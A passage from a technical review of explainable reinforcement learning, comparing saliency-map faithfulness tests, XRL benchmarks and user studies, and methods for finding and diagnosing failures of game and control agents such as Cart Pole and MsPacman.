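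No method did well on all four versions of the test. With noise as the filler, the random maps had the best advantage scores in the main comparison for Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the best method) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). These leads are tiny compared with the variation between states, so the random maps were not better. But no method beat them in either game, even though Huber and colleagues searched 4,918 combinations of settings for good insertion scores.

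Much depended on the filler. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records the change in the output, has to fill the patch with something too, and so does SARFA. These are the results for Pac-Man:

| Map | Output measured | Insertion with black | Insertion with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
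| Random | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA, black patches | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred patches | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the patches change from black to grey, occlusion moves from far above the random maps to below them in one column, and the reverse happens in the other. Since the agent is the same throughout, an occlusion map shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of damage, and a different type can give a different ranking of the same pixels.

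### Randomising the network's weights

Another test changes the agent instead of the frame. Huber and colleagues replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on back to the input. After each step they drew a new map of the same frame and compared it with the original. If the map hardly changes when the learned weights are replaced, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

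Most of the methods passed, but the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious problem, because the output layer turns the network's features into a value for each action. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's score made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The fault was therefore in the formula ½‖z − z′‖², which adds up the score changes for every action, including those the agent did not take.

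The test can also raise a false alarm. LIME divides the frame into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same importance. The borders between segments stay in place even when the importance changes, so a similarity measure based on edges gave the maps a high similarity score, while two other measures did not.

Passing the test shows very little, because an inverted version of a good map, which highlights the least important pixels, would change just as much when the weights are randomized. Huber and colleagues therefore used the test only to find methods that don't work at all, not to rank the others.

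### Rebuilding the action from the map

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues test whether an explanation contains enough information to predict the agent's action. For each object in the frame, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, they use the attribution method to find the action that the object supports most strongly. The objects within a certain distance of the player then vote. The agreement score is the share of frames in which the winning action matches the agent's choice.

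Suppose two pellets, at distances 1 and 2, favour "west", and three pellets, at distances 3, 4 and 5, favour "north". The vote gives "west" with a limit of 2 and "north" with a limit of 5. Chen and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by exp(−distance²), which gives "west" about 0.39 and "north" about 0.0001.

In a simple grid version of Pac-Man with four actions, occlusion with weighted votes reached an agreement of 0.68 with the agent's actions. Gradient methods reached 0.27 to 0.30, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The best scores in the Atari games were lower, at 0.40 in Pac-Man, 0.38 in Space Invaders and 0.46 in Breakout. Even the best Atari reconstruction therefore missed the agent's action in more than half of the frames.

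These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues report the distance limit that gave the best agreement on the same frames. They wrote the distance rules by hand. In Breakout, for example, the distance to a brick depends on how many other bricks are in the way. They justify the rule for Pac-Man by showing that removing distant objects seldom changed the agent's action, but a good rule may predict the action without the attributions. A program that always moves towards the nearest pellet might often agree with a competent Pac-Man agent. Running the vote with each pellet's direction in place of its attribution would show how much the attributions add.

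### When a masked frame is unlike anything the agent has seen

Insertion, deletion and most attribution methods show the agent pictures that the game never produces. If the agent changes its action when someone blacks out the ball, it may have needed the ball, or it may have reacted to a kind of black square it never saw in training. A network gives some output for any picture, but training does not ensure that this output is sensible for pictures far from those it has seen.

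Huber and colleagues found a clear sign of this in their agents, which sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the original. An agent that responded cautiously to missing information would not do that. This result also means that some of the change recorded in an insertion test comes from the filler, not the restored pixels.

One remedy is a gentler filler, such as the blur Greydanus and colleagues chose. But in the benchmark, maps made with blur did well only when the test used noise and did poorly when it used black. Testing with several fillers can show that the results depend on the filler, but not which result to believe. A better check would be to remove an unmarked region of similar size as a control, which most of VisionMask's edited frames lacked.

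Atrey and colleagues edited the game state, so the game itself drew the altered screen. This method requires a game whose state can be edited, and the resulting screen may still be unfamiliar to the agent. In normal play, an Amidar score never starts at 3,000 and counts down. Some of the lost reward may therefore show that the agent handles strange numbers badly, rather than that it normally relies on the score.

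A third remedy is to train the model on the kinds of altered input that explanations will use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which concerns text models, includes in its definition of faithfulness the requirement that an explanation rely only on kinds of alteration covered in training. For a game agent, this could mean hiding random patches during training. But this has to be done before anyone asks for an explanation, and it produces a different agent that has learned to cope with missing patches. It also covers only the types of mask used in training.

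Researchers can also test explanation methods on systems whose behavior they can already explain. Greydanus and colleagues did this with hint pixels, and *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that this was the only case where they verified their maps. The paper proposes using the Atari console itself as a complex test system whose mechanism is fully known. Testing on the console would expose methods that give wrong answers, but a method that succeeds on its circuits and program could still fail on a trained network.

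### Whether maps and selected episodes help people

Faithfulness tests don't measure whether people can use an explanation. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps and short clips of an agent at selected moments in one user study, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. Some participants saw clips of situations likely to occur in play. Others saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that picks important moments by comparing the Q-values of the available actions and skips moments too similar to ones already chosen. Half of the conditions added saliency maps to the clips.

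The participants judged agents trained to play Pac-Man. In one task they decided which of two agents performed better, and in the other they described an agent's strategy. Those who saw important moments did significantly better on both tasks than those who saw likely ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information the agent relied on.

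Earlier studies had found similarly little benefit from the maps. In two studies of image classifiers, maps improved people's predictions of the model's answer, but people were still right only about 60% of the time. Two studies of reinforcement learning agents found that maps gave people no clear advantage in predicting the agent's next action.

In their benchmark, Huber and colleagues needed ten states that could represent 1,000 when comparing settings for the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did worse than random selection when it allowed similar states. When it required very different states, the ten ranked the settings almost as the full thousand did, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. This is encouraging for explanations that use a few moments, though variety seems to matter as well as importance. The comparison measured how well the states represented a stretch of play and did not test how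 well people understood it.

### XRL-Bench and later benchmarks

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, tried to provide a common set of agents, explanation methods and tests. Two of the tests set to zero the parts of the input that an explanation rates either most or least important, then count how often the agent keeps its action. A good explanation gives a low count for the most important parts and a high count for the least important. Two other tests add a little random noise to the same parts, and a fifth measures how stable the explanation is.

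The table shows how often DQN agents kept the same action after pixels were hidden, averaged over different numbers of hidden pixels. The first three methods use gradients to pass credit back through the network.

| Method | Breakout, important pixels hidden | Breakout, unimportant pixels hidden | Pong, important pixels hidden | Pong, unimportant pixels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
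| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.148 | 0.150 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are much more faithful than methods that alter the input. The gap is large in Breakout, but in Pong the agent kept its action only about 16% of the time even when the hidden pixels were supposedly unimportant, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six actions. Blacking out almost any part of the frame seems to have disrupted this agent, so the test is weak evidence of which pixels it used.

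The procedure also favoured the gradient methods. Their scores can be negative, so Xiong and colleagues ranked the pixels both with and without the sign and kept the better result. SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and they get only one attempt. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite using the agreement score, on which occlusion usually beat gradients. Until the tests agree better, anyone who claims that one family of methods is more faithful has to say which test they used.

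A case from Naraka: Bladepoint is more convincing than the rankings, because a repair confirmed the explanation. The game's computer-controlled fighters kept repeating an attack instead of following it with a special move. Xiong and colleagues fitted decision trees to the recorded states and actions, then explained the trees. The main reason they found for the missing move was an input that marked it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that kept the game from registering that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the combination. This is a single success reported by the method's developers, and the agents' inputs were named quantities rather than pixels.

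Later researchers have called for better measures of what people learn from explanations. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends collecting objective measures alongside people's opinions and testing on standard benchmarks. One such measure is whether people can identify an agent's goal, the task used in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) combined automatic tests with a user study. They found that causal explanations had problems with faithfulness, and that an explanation's perceived usefulness depended on whether people wanted to predict the agent or understand it.

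*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor to Atrey's experiments, a benchmark that uses the open-world survival game Crafter. It has three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model answers a question about an agent, and a second language model turns the answer into five predictions, each pairing a change to the game state with the action the agent should then take. The benchmark makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions.

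Across 41 scenarios, a language model without explanation tools scored 0.14 for faithfulness, but 0.85 for informativeness and 0.99 for fluency. A dashboard of standard explanation tools scored highest for faithfulness among the existing approaches, at 0.20. Kim and colleagues then added a step that tests each claim on the agent before giving the answer. For example, if a draft includes the claim that the agent made a pickaxe to gather iron, the program removes the iron and checks whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. This raised faithfulness to 0.46, while informativeness stayed at 0.90. Asking the language model to reconsider its answer without running the agent gave a faithfulness score of only 0.18.

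The gain is large, but the verification step and the benchmark both edit the state and run the agent, so the method checks its explanations with the same kind of test that later scores them. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so the test may be easier for a cautious explanation with a few simple claims than for an ambitious one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading faithfulness together with informativeness, and warn that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an explanation.

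## From a failed test to its cause

The engineers who repaired the fighters in Naraka: Bladepoint started from a fault that anyone could see on the screen. A well-trained agent's faults are harder to find because it succeeds almost every time. Testers run the agent from many starting configurations of the environment, each a test case that it passes or fails, and list the ones it fails. An investigator then knows where to look, but not why the agent failed.

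### Finding rare failures

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested agents on four simulated control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A test case sets the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent fails if, within 500 steps, the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Lunar Lander, a test case is the initial push on a descending spacecraft. In Mountain Car, a weak car has 200 steps to build up momentum and climb a hill. In Humanoid, a walking robot must stay up for 1,000 steps after small changes to 47 joint positions and velocities.

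Lin and colleagues repeated the training until each agent failed at least once, but fewer than 500 times, in 100,000 random tests. Many testing methods search for low rewards. In Cart Pole, rewards can't guide that search because every passing test earns exactly 500, whether the agent nearly failed or succeeded easily.

Their method, Prior Random Testing, ignores rewards and places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones. Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.2 and 0.6. A test at 0.4 would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbour, while a test at 1 would be 0.4 away, so the method picks a value at or near 1. It sets one variable at a time, starting with the variable with the largest gap. When setting the next one, it considers only the earlier tests close to the value just chosen.

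This rule favours the ends of each range, which suits tasks where extreme starts are the hardest. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues judged a motionless car in the middle of the range to be the hardest start, so they remapped the values to try the middle first.

They compared the method with random testing and four existing methods. *MDPFuzz* (2021) and CureFuzz alter earlier tests and rely mainly on rewards. QD is a search method that also uses rewards, and G-Model trains a generative model to produce test cases. The table shows the average number of tests each approach needed to find its first failure, over 20 runs.

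| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 62.65 | 491.5 | 657.5 (G-Model) |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70.15 | 532.8 | 566.9 (QD) |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444.3 | 2,177.1 | 96.0 (MDPFuzz) |
| Humanoid | 112 | 524.9 | 1,261.3 | 1,116.6 (CureFuzz) |

The failure counts give a rough check on the random results. With 226 failures in 100,000 tests, a random tester should need about 442 tests to find one, close to the 491.5 observed. For Humanoid, the expected number is about 893, so the random runs were probably unlucky. Compared with that number, Prior Random Testing saves 41% of the tests, less than the 58% implied by the table. Its lead over CureFuzz and QD in Humanoid was also not statistically significant. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, its advantage is too large to be explained by luck.

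MDPFuzz did better in Mountain Car because low-reward starts surrounded the failures and led the search towards them. Prior Random Testing targeted a position of about −0.5, but the failures were closer to −0.3. Prior Random Testing still found its first failure sooner, in 2.20 seconds compared with 4.68 for MDPFuzz. The count of 96 tests also seems to exclude the 2,000 passing tests that MDPFuzz needed as preparation.

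### Clustered and scattered failures

Lin and colleagues then mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms, leaving out Humanoid because its 47 dimensions are too many to map. Some failures formed blocks, usually in the regions the team had expected to be hard. Others were isolated points surrounded by passing tests.

A block of failures is easier to diagnose than an isolated failure. The failures in a block may share a cause, so an investigator can form a hypothesis from some of them and test it on the rest. With an isolated failure, the investigator can compare it with many passing neighbours but has no second failure to test the hypothesis on.

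Similar blocks appeared with different algorithms, so Lin and colleagues conclude that where failures occur depends largely on the environment and not on the agent. Their Cart Pole results suggest a limit to this conclusion. The main Cart Pole agent's failures were on the left side of the range, including starts with the cart near the left limit and hardly moving. But Cart Pole is symmetrical, so reversing the sign of all four starting values and swapping the two pushes gives an equally difficult test on the right. Difficulty may explain why the agent's failures occur near an edge, but they occur near only one, so the agent must have learned to handle the two sides differently.

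Lin and colleagues also trained other agents to confirm that the failing starts in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car were solvable. The tested agent's actions were therefore at fault, but the list of failing starts does not identify which actions caused the failures. A Cart Pole episode can include hundreds of pushes, and a start marked "failed" doesn't show whether the pole fell or the cart left the track.

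### Methods that learn to predict failure

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses an agent's training history to choose tests. Its tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the starting configurations of training episodes, each labelled as a pass or a failure. Indago then searches for new configurations with a high predicted risk of failure and runs only the most promising ones in the simulator. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generates many configurations and picks the riskiest.

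Indago uses saliency to decide which part of a configuration to change. In a parking task, for example, the saliency scores might show that the position of one parked car has the largest effect on the predicted risk. These scores don't explain the agent, because they are computed from the classifier's gradients without using the agent's own network.

Failures recorded during training can also be out of date, because the agent keeps learning. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 4,547 parking configurations with the final agent. More than half of the recorded failures (71) became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

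DreamTest's predictor learns how episodes unfold. For each configuration, it generates several artificial episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. On three tasks, the best pairings of this predictor with a search algorithm found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best rivals in the same number of simulator runs. Someone could inspect the artificial episodes to see where things go wrong, but a learned imitation of the agent chooses the actions in them, so the agent itself might not make the same mistakes.

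STARLA, introduced in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), comes closest to combining testing with an explanation. It searches for faulty episodes of DQN agents. STARLA divides each action's Q-value by a bucket size d and rounds up, then groups states with the same numbers for every action into one "abstract state". A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then predicts whether an episode is faulty from its abstract states.

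Prediction accuracy depends heavily on the bucket size. For a Cart Pole agent, buckets of 0.005 gave 195,073 abstract states and 63% accuracy, buckets of 1 gave 1,035 states and 97% accuracy, and buckets of 100 gave four states and 77% accuracy. A genetic algorithm uses these predictions, together with low reward and uncertain choices of action, to assemble new episodes from parts of old ones. With the same number of executed episodes, STARLA found 2,367 faulty Cart Pole episodes on average and random testing found 1,789.

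Zolfagharian and colleagues then fitted decision trees to describe the faults. One rule classifies an episode as faulty if it includes abstract states 12 and 23 but not state 5. To interpret the rule, they looked at the cart's typical position and the pole's typical angle in each state. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right-hand border and the pole leans strongly to the right. In state 5, the cart is further from the border and the pole is nearly upright. The explanation is sparse because it involves only three kinds of situation.

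But the rule describes how the failure ends. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that when the cart is near the border and the pole is leaning towards the border, the agent has no choice but to push the cart across. The mistake must have come earlier, when the agent still had a choice. EDGE's explanations of lost Pong games had the same problem.

An abstract state can also group states in which the agent takes different actions, although the paper states that the action is the same throughout. With buckets of 1, a state with Q-values of 4.2 for "left" and 4.8 for "right" gets the same bucket numbers as a state with those values reversed, but the agent would push in opposite directions.

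In Cart Pole, the trees reached a median precision of 98.75% and recall of 98.90% on data with equal numbers of faulty and faultless episodes. At the same error rates, only about 15% of a tree's warnings would be correct for an agent that fails in 226 of 100,000 tests. The faulty episodes also came from STARLA's search and the faultless ones from random runs, so a tree may have learned to detect signs of the search as well as the faults. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest retraining the agent on the faulty episodes but do not report doing so.

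### The MsPacman diagnosis

Dao and Lee tried to diagnose an agent's weakness from its snapshots, the few stored frames that DRL-Monitor uses to reproduce an agent's values. The agent was a Double DQN that played MsPacman poorly. After 2.4 million training steps, Dao examined the three snapshots with the largest weights. One had a negative weight, which suggested that the agent had learned to avoid a ghost. The other two had positive weights and showed the agent heading for food with a ghost nearby. Dao concluded that the agent valued food too highly compared with its own survival and called this the key reason it could not reach human level. Dao suggested that the cause was an imbalance between positive and negative rewards in the replay buffer.

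Dao and Lee (2019), in *Evidence-Based Debugging with DRL-Monitor*, present a debugging case study with the same diagnosis. The game, type of agent and training stages match, so this is probably the same experiment rather than independent support. They report that the agent had learned by 300,000 steps that standing still was bad and by 1.2 million that food was valuable. At 2.4 million steps, it still went for food when a ghost was in the way, a bias they say "needs to be fixed".

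Neither account describes fixing the agent. Dao and Lee define debugging as trying to get better-performing models and propose training the agent on the evidence, but their case study ends with the diagnosis. Dao later included MsPacman in replay experiments and reported a noticeable improvement. But those experiments replayed everything the monitor had tagged, not just encounters with ghosts near food. Dao also did not check whether the agent had stopped running into ghosts, so the improvement doesn't show whether the diagnosis was correct.

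The evidence can also be read in other ways. Points in MsPacman are positive, so moving towards food can have a positive value even when another move would be better. If the Q-value is 40 for going towards the food and 55 for turning away, the agent turns away, yet a snapshot of the first move could still have a positive weight. The move in a snapshot may also have been random, because DQN agents make random moves while they explore. Comparing the Q-values of all the actions in those two frames would have shown whether going towards the ghost had the highest value.

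Even if it did, the replay buffer may not be the cause. In the game as Dao describes it, the agent loses a life when a ghost catches it but doesn't lose points. An agent trained only on points could therefore take too many risks even with a balanced buffer. The two causes need different fixes. One could train some agents with a rebalanced buffer and others with a penalty for losing a life. One could then place a ghost between the player and the food at various distances and count how often each agent runs into it.

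### Locating faults by other means

A standard way to find faulty lines of code is to compare the lines that run in passing and failing tests. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) applies this idea to an agent's decisions. It runs the agent many times, replacing its action with a default one in some states. For each state, it counts the passes and failures with the agent's own action and with the default, then ranks the states by a score based on these four counts.

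Suppose the agent passes 45 of 50 runs when it keeps its own action in state A, but only 10 of 50 when it takes the default action there. In state B, it passes 20 of 50 with its own action and 40 of 50 with the default. State A would come first in a ranking of the decisions that help the agent most. Someone looking for the cause of failures would want state B, because the agent passes more often there with the default action than with its own.

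Like StateMask, this method changes actions and observes the result. It could narrow a failed test down to a few states, but it does not show what in those states led the agent to its choice.

Other work looks for faults in the program that trains the agent. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes a developer whose DQN failed to learn Cart Pole because the code did not make it explore enough. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) introduces a tool that detects symptoms of such faults during training and suggests remedies. Snapshots or masks would help little with a missing exploration step, because the failure comes from what the agent never experienced.

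Some explanations are meant to help people judge an agent before they accept it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) uses a generative network to create altered game images as explanations, and reports that these helped people without machine learning expertise identify a flawed agent. However, the study already included a flawed agent and did not need a test generator to find its failures.

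No published study seems to take failures from a test generator, explain them with snapshots, masks or learned critical steps, and then confirm the explanation with a repair. STARLA generates tests and provides a sparse description, but it doesn't attempt a repair. EDGE, StateMask and RICE include repairs, but they start from ordinary episodes.

### A proposed diagnosis for Cart Pole

The following procedure is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It concerns an agent like the one Lin and colleagues tested, which was trained with PPO and failed mainly on the left.

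The investigator first selects a failing start, such as a cart at −0.88 with the pole nearly upright, and a nearby start that passes, such as the same pole with the cart at −0.80. The mirror image of the failing start, with the cart at 0.88, is equally difficult and provides a second comparison. Lin and colleagues ran every test with a single random seed, so the failing test is worth repeating with other seeds. The recording should also show how the agent fails. For example, the cart might run off the left end of the track while the pole is still up.

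The next step is to find where the failing and passing episodes diverge and compare the evidence at that point. For a PPO agent, the evidence has to be about the actor, so the snapshot model would reproduce the actor's preference for "left" over "right", ln(π(left)/π(right)), instead of the critic's value. The table shows how much the snapshots contribute to this number in each episode.

| Snapshot | Contribution in the failing episode | Contribution in the passing episode |
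|---|---|---|
| Cart near the left limit, agent pushes right | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| All others | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Total | −0.4 (pushes right) | +0.3 (pushes left) |

The first snapshot accounts for 0.6 of the difference of 0.7. This suggests that when the cart is near the left limit, the agent pushes it right to get away from the edge. This is a mistake if the pole is upright, because pushing the cart right tips the pole to the left, and the agent then has to chase it left, towards the edge. To move right safely, the agent must first push left so that the pole leans to the right.

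The snapshots only suggest this hypothesis, since other snapshots might reproduce the actor equally well. Two interventions could test it:

- **Change what the agent observes.** The investigator leaves the cart where it is but reports a position closer to the centre. If the agent switches from "right" to "left", its choice depends on the position. Moving the real cart would be a poor test of this, because extra room could save the agent even if it acted no differently.
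- **Change what the agent does.** The investigator forces a few pushes to the left at the suspected moment and then lets the agent continue. If it now passes, the original pushes were a mistake. Forcing the same number of changed actions at other moments provides a control.

If the tests don't rule out the hypothesis, the next step is to give the agent extra training from starts near the left limit. The investigator should also give a copy of the agent the same amount of extra training from ordinary starts, as in the comparison with random states in *RICE*, and repeat both with several seeds. This control is essential because failures appear and disappear as an agent learns, as DreamTest's 71 and 20 changed results show. Extra training near the left limit might also fix a different fault there, so the investigator should check that the retrained agent now pushes left at the moments where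 it used to push right.

The final test should use starts that were not used in the diagnosis or the training, because an agent that passes the old failing starts may have learned only those cases. Passing 1,000 random tests in a row is weak evidence of a repair, since an agent that fails 226 times in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of doing so. With 100,000 new tests, a drop from about 226 failures to 113 would be clear. These tests should cover the whole range, because a repair on the left could cause new failures on the right.

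### Failures that leave no snapshot

The proposal makes up for a weakness of snapshots by starting from known failures. If the monitor is given only ordinary play, it may never receive a failing episode to store. Even when it does, whether the failing state becomes a snapshot depends on the critic's rating of it. What follows is an inference from the selection rule, not a published result.

In the earlier example with three frames, frame 2 became a snapshot when its value was 5 but not when it was 9. Suppose frame 2 is a state from which the agent fails. The snapshots include it if the critic's value reflects the danger and is 5, but they contain no sign of the failure if the value is too high, at 9.

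The model predicts a value of zero for a state that resembles no other. The selection rule, q² > s, then reduces to t² > σ², where t is the critic's value for the state and σ² is the noise variance. An isolated failing state is therefore left out of the snapshots when the critic correctly rates it close to zero. If the critic wrongly rates it at 9, it becomes a snapshot, but its positive weight makes it look like an example of good play.

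The linear kernel that Dao used in 2021 makes this problem worse. With it, a few hundred ordinary frames can be enough to reproduce the critic's output exactly, including its low value for a dangerous state. Adding the dangerous state then does not improve the fit, even when the critic values that state correctly.

Test results offer a way around this because they show what happened after each start. Suppose a Cart Pole agent earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99. After discounting, surviving all 500 steps is worth about 99 points, and failing after 120 steps is worth about 70. If the critic gives the failing start a value of 98, its error is about 28 points. A snapshot model could be fitted to these errors instead of the critic's values, using both failing and passing tests, and the failing start would then stand out for its large error. Such a model could find the situations where the critic's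 values are wrong, but the reason for the wrong push would still have to come from the actor.
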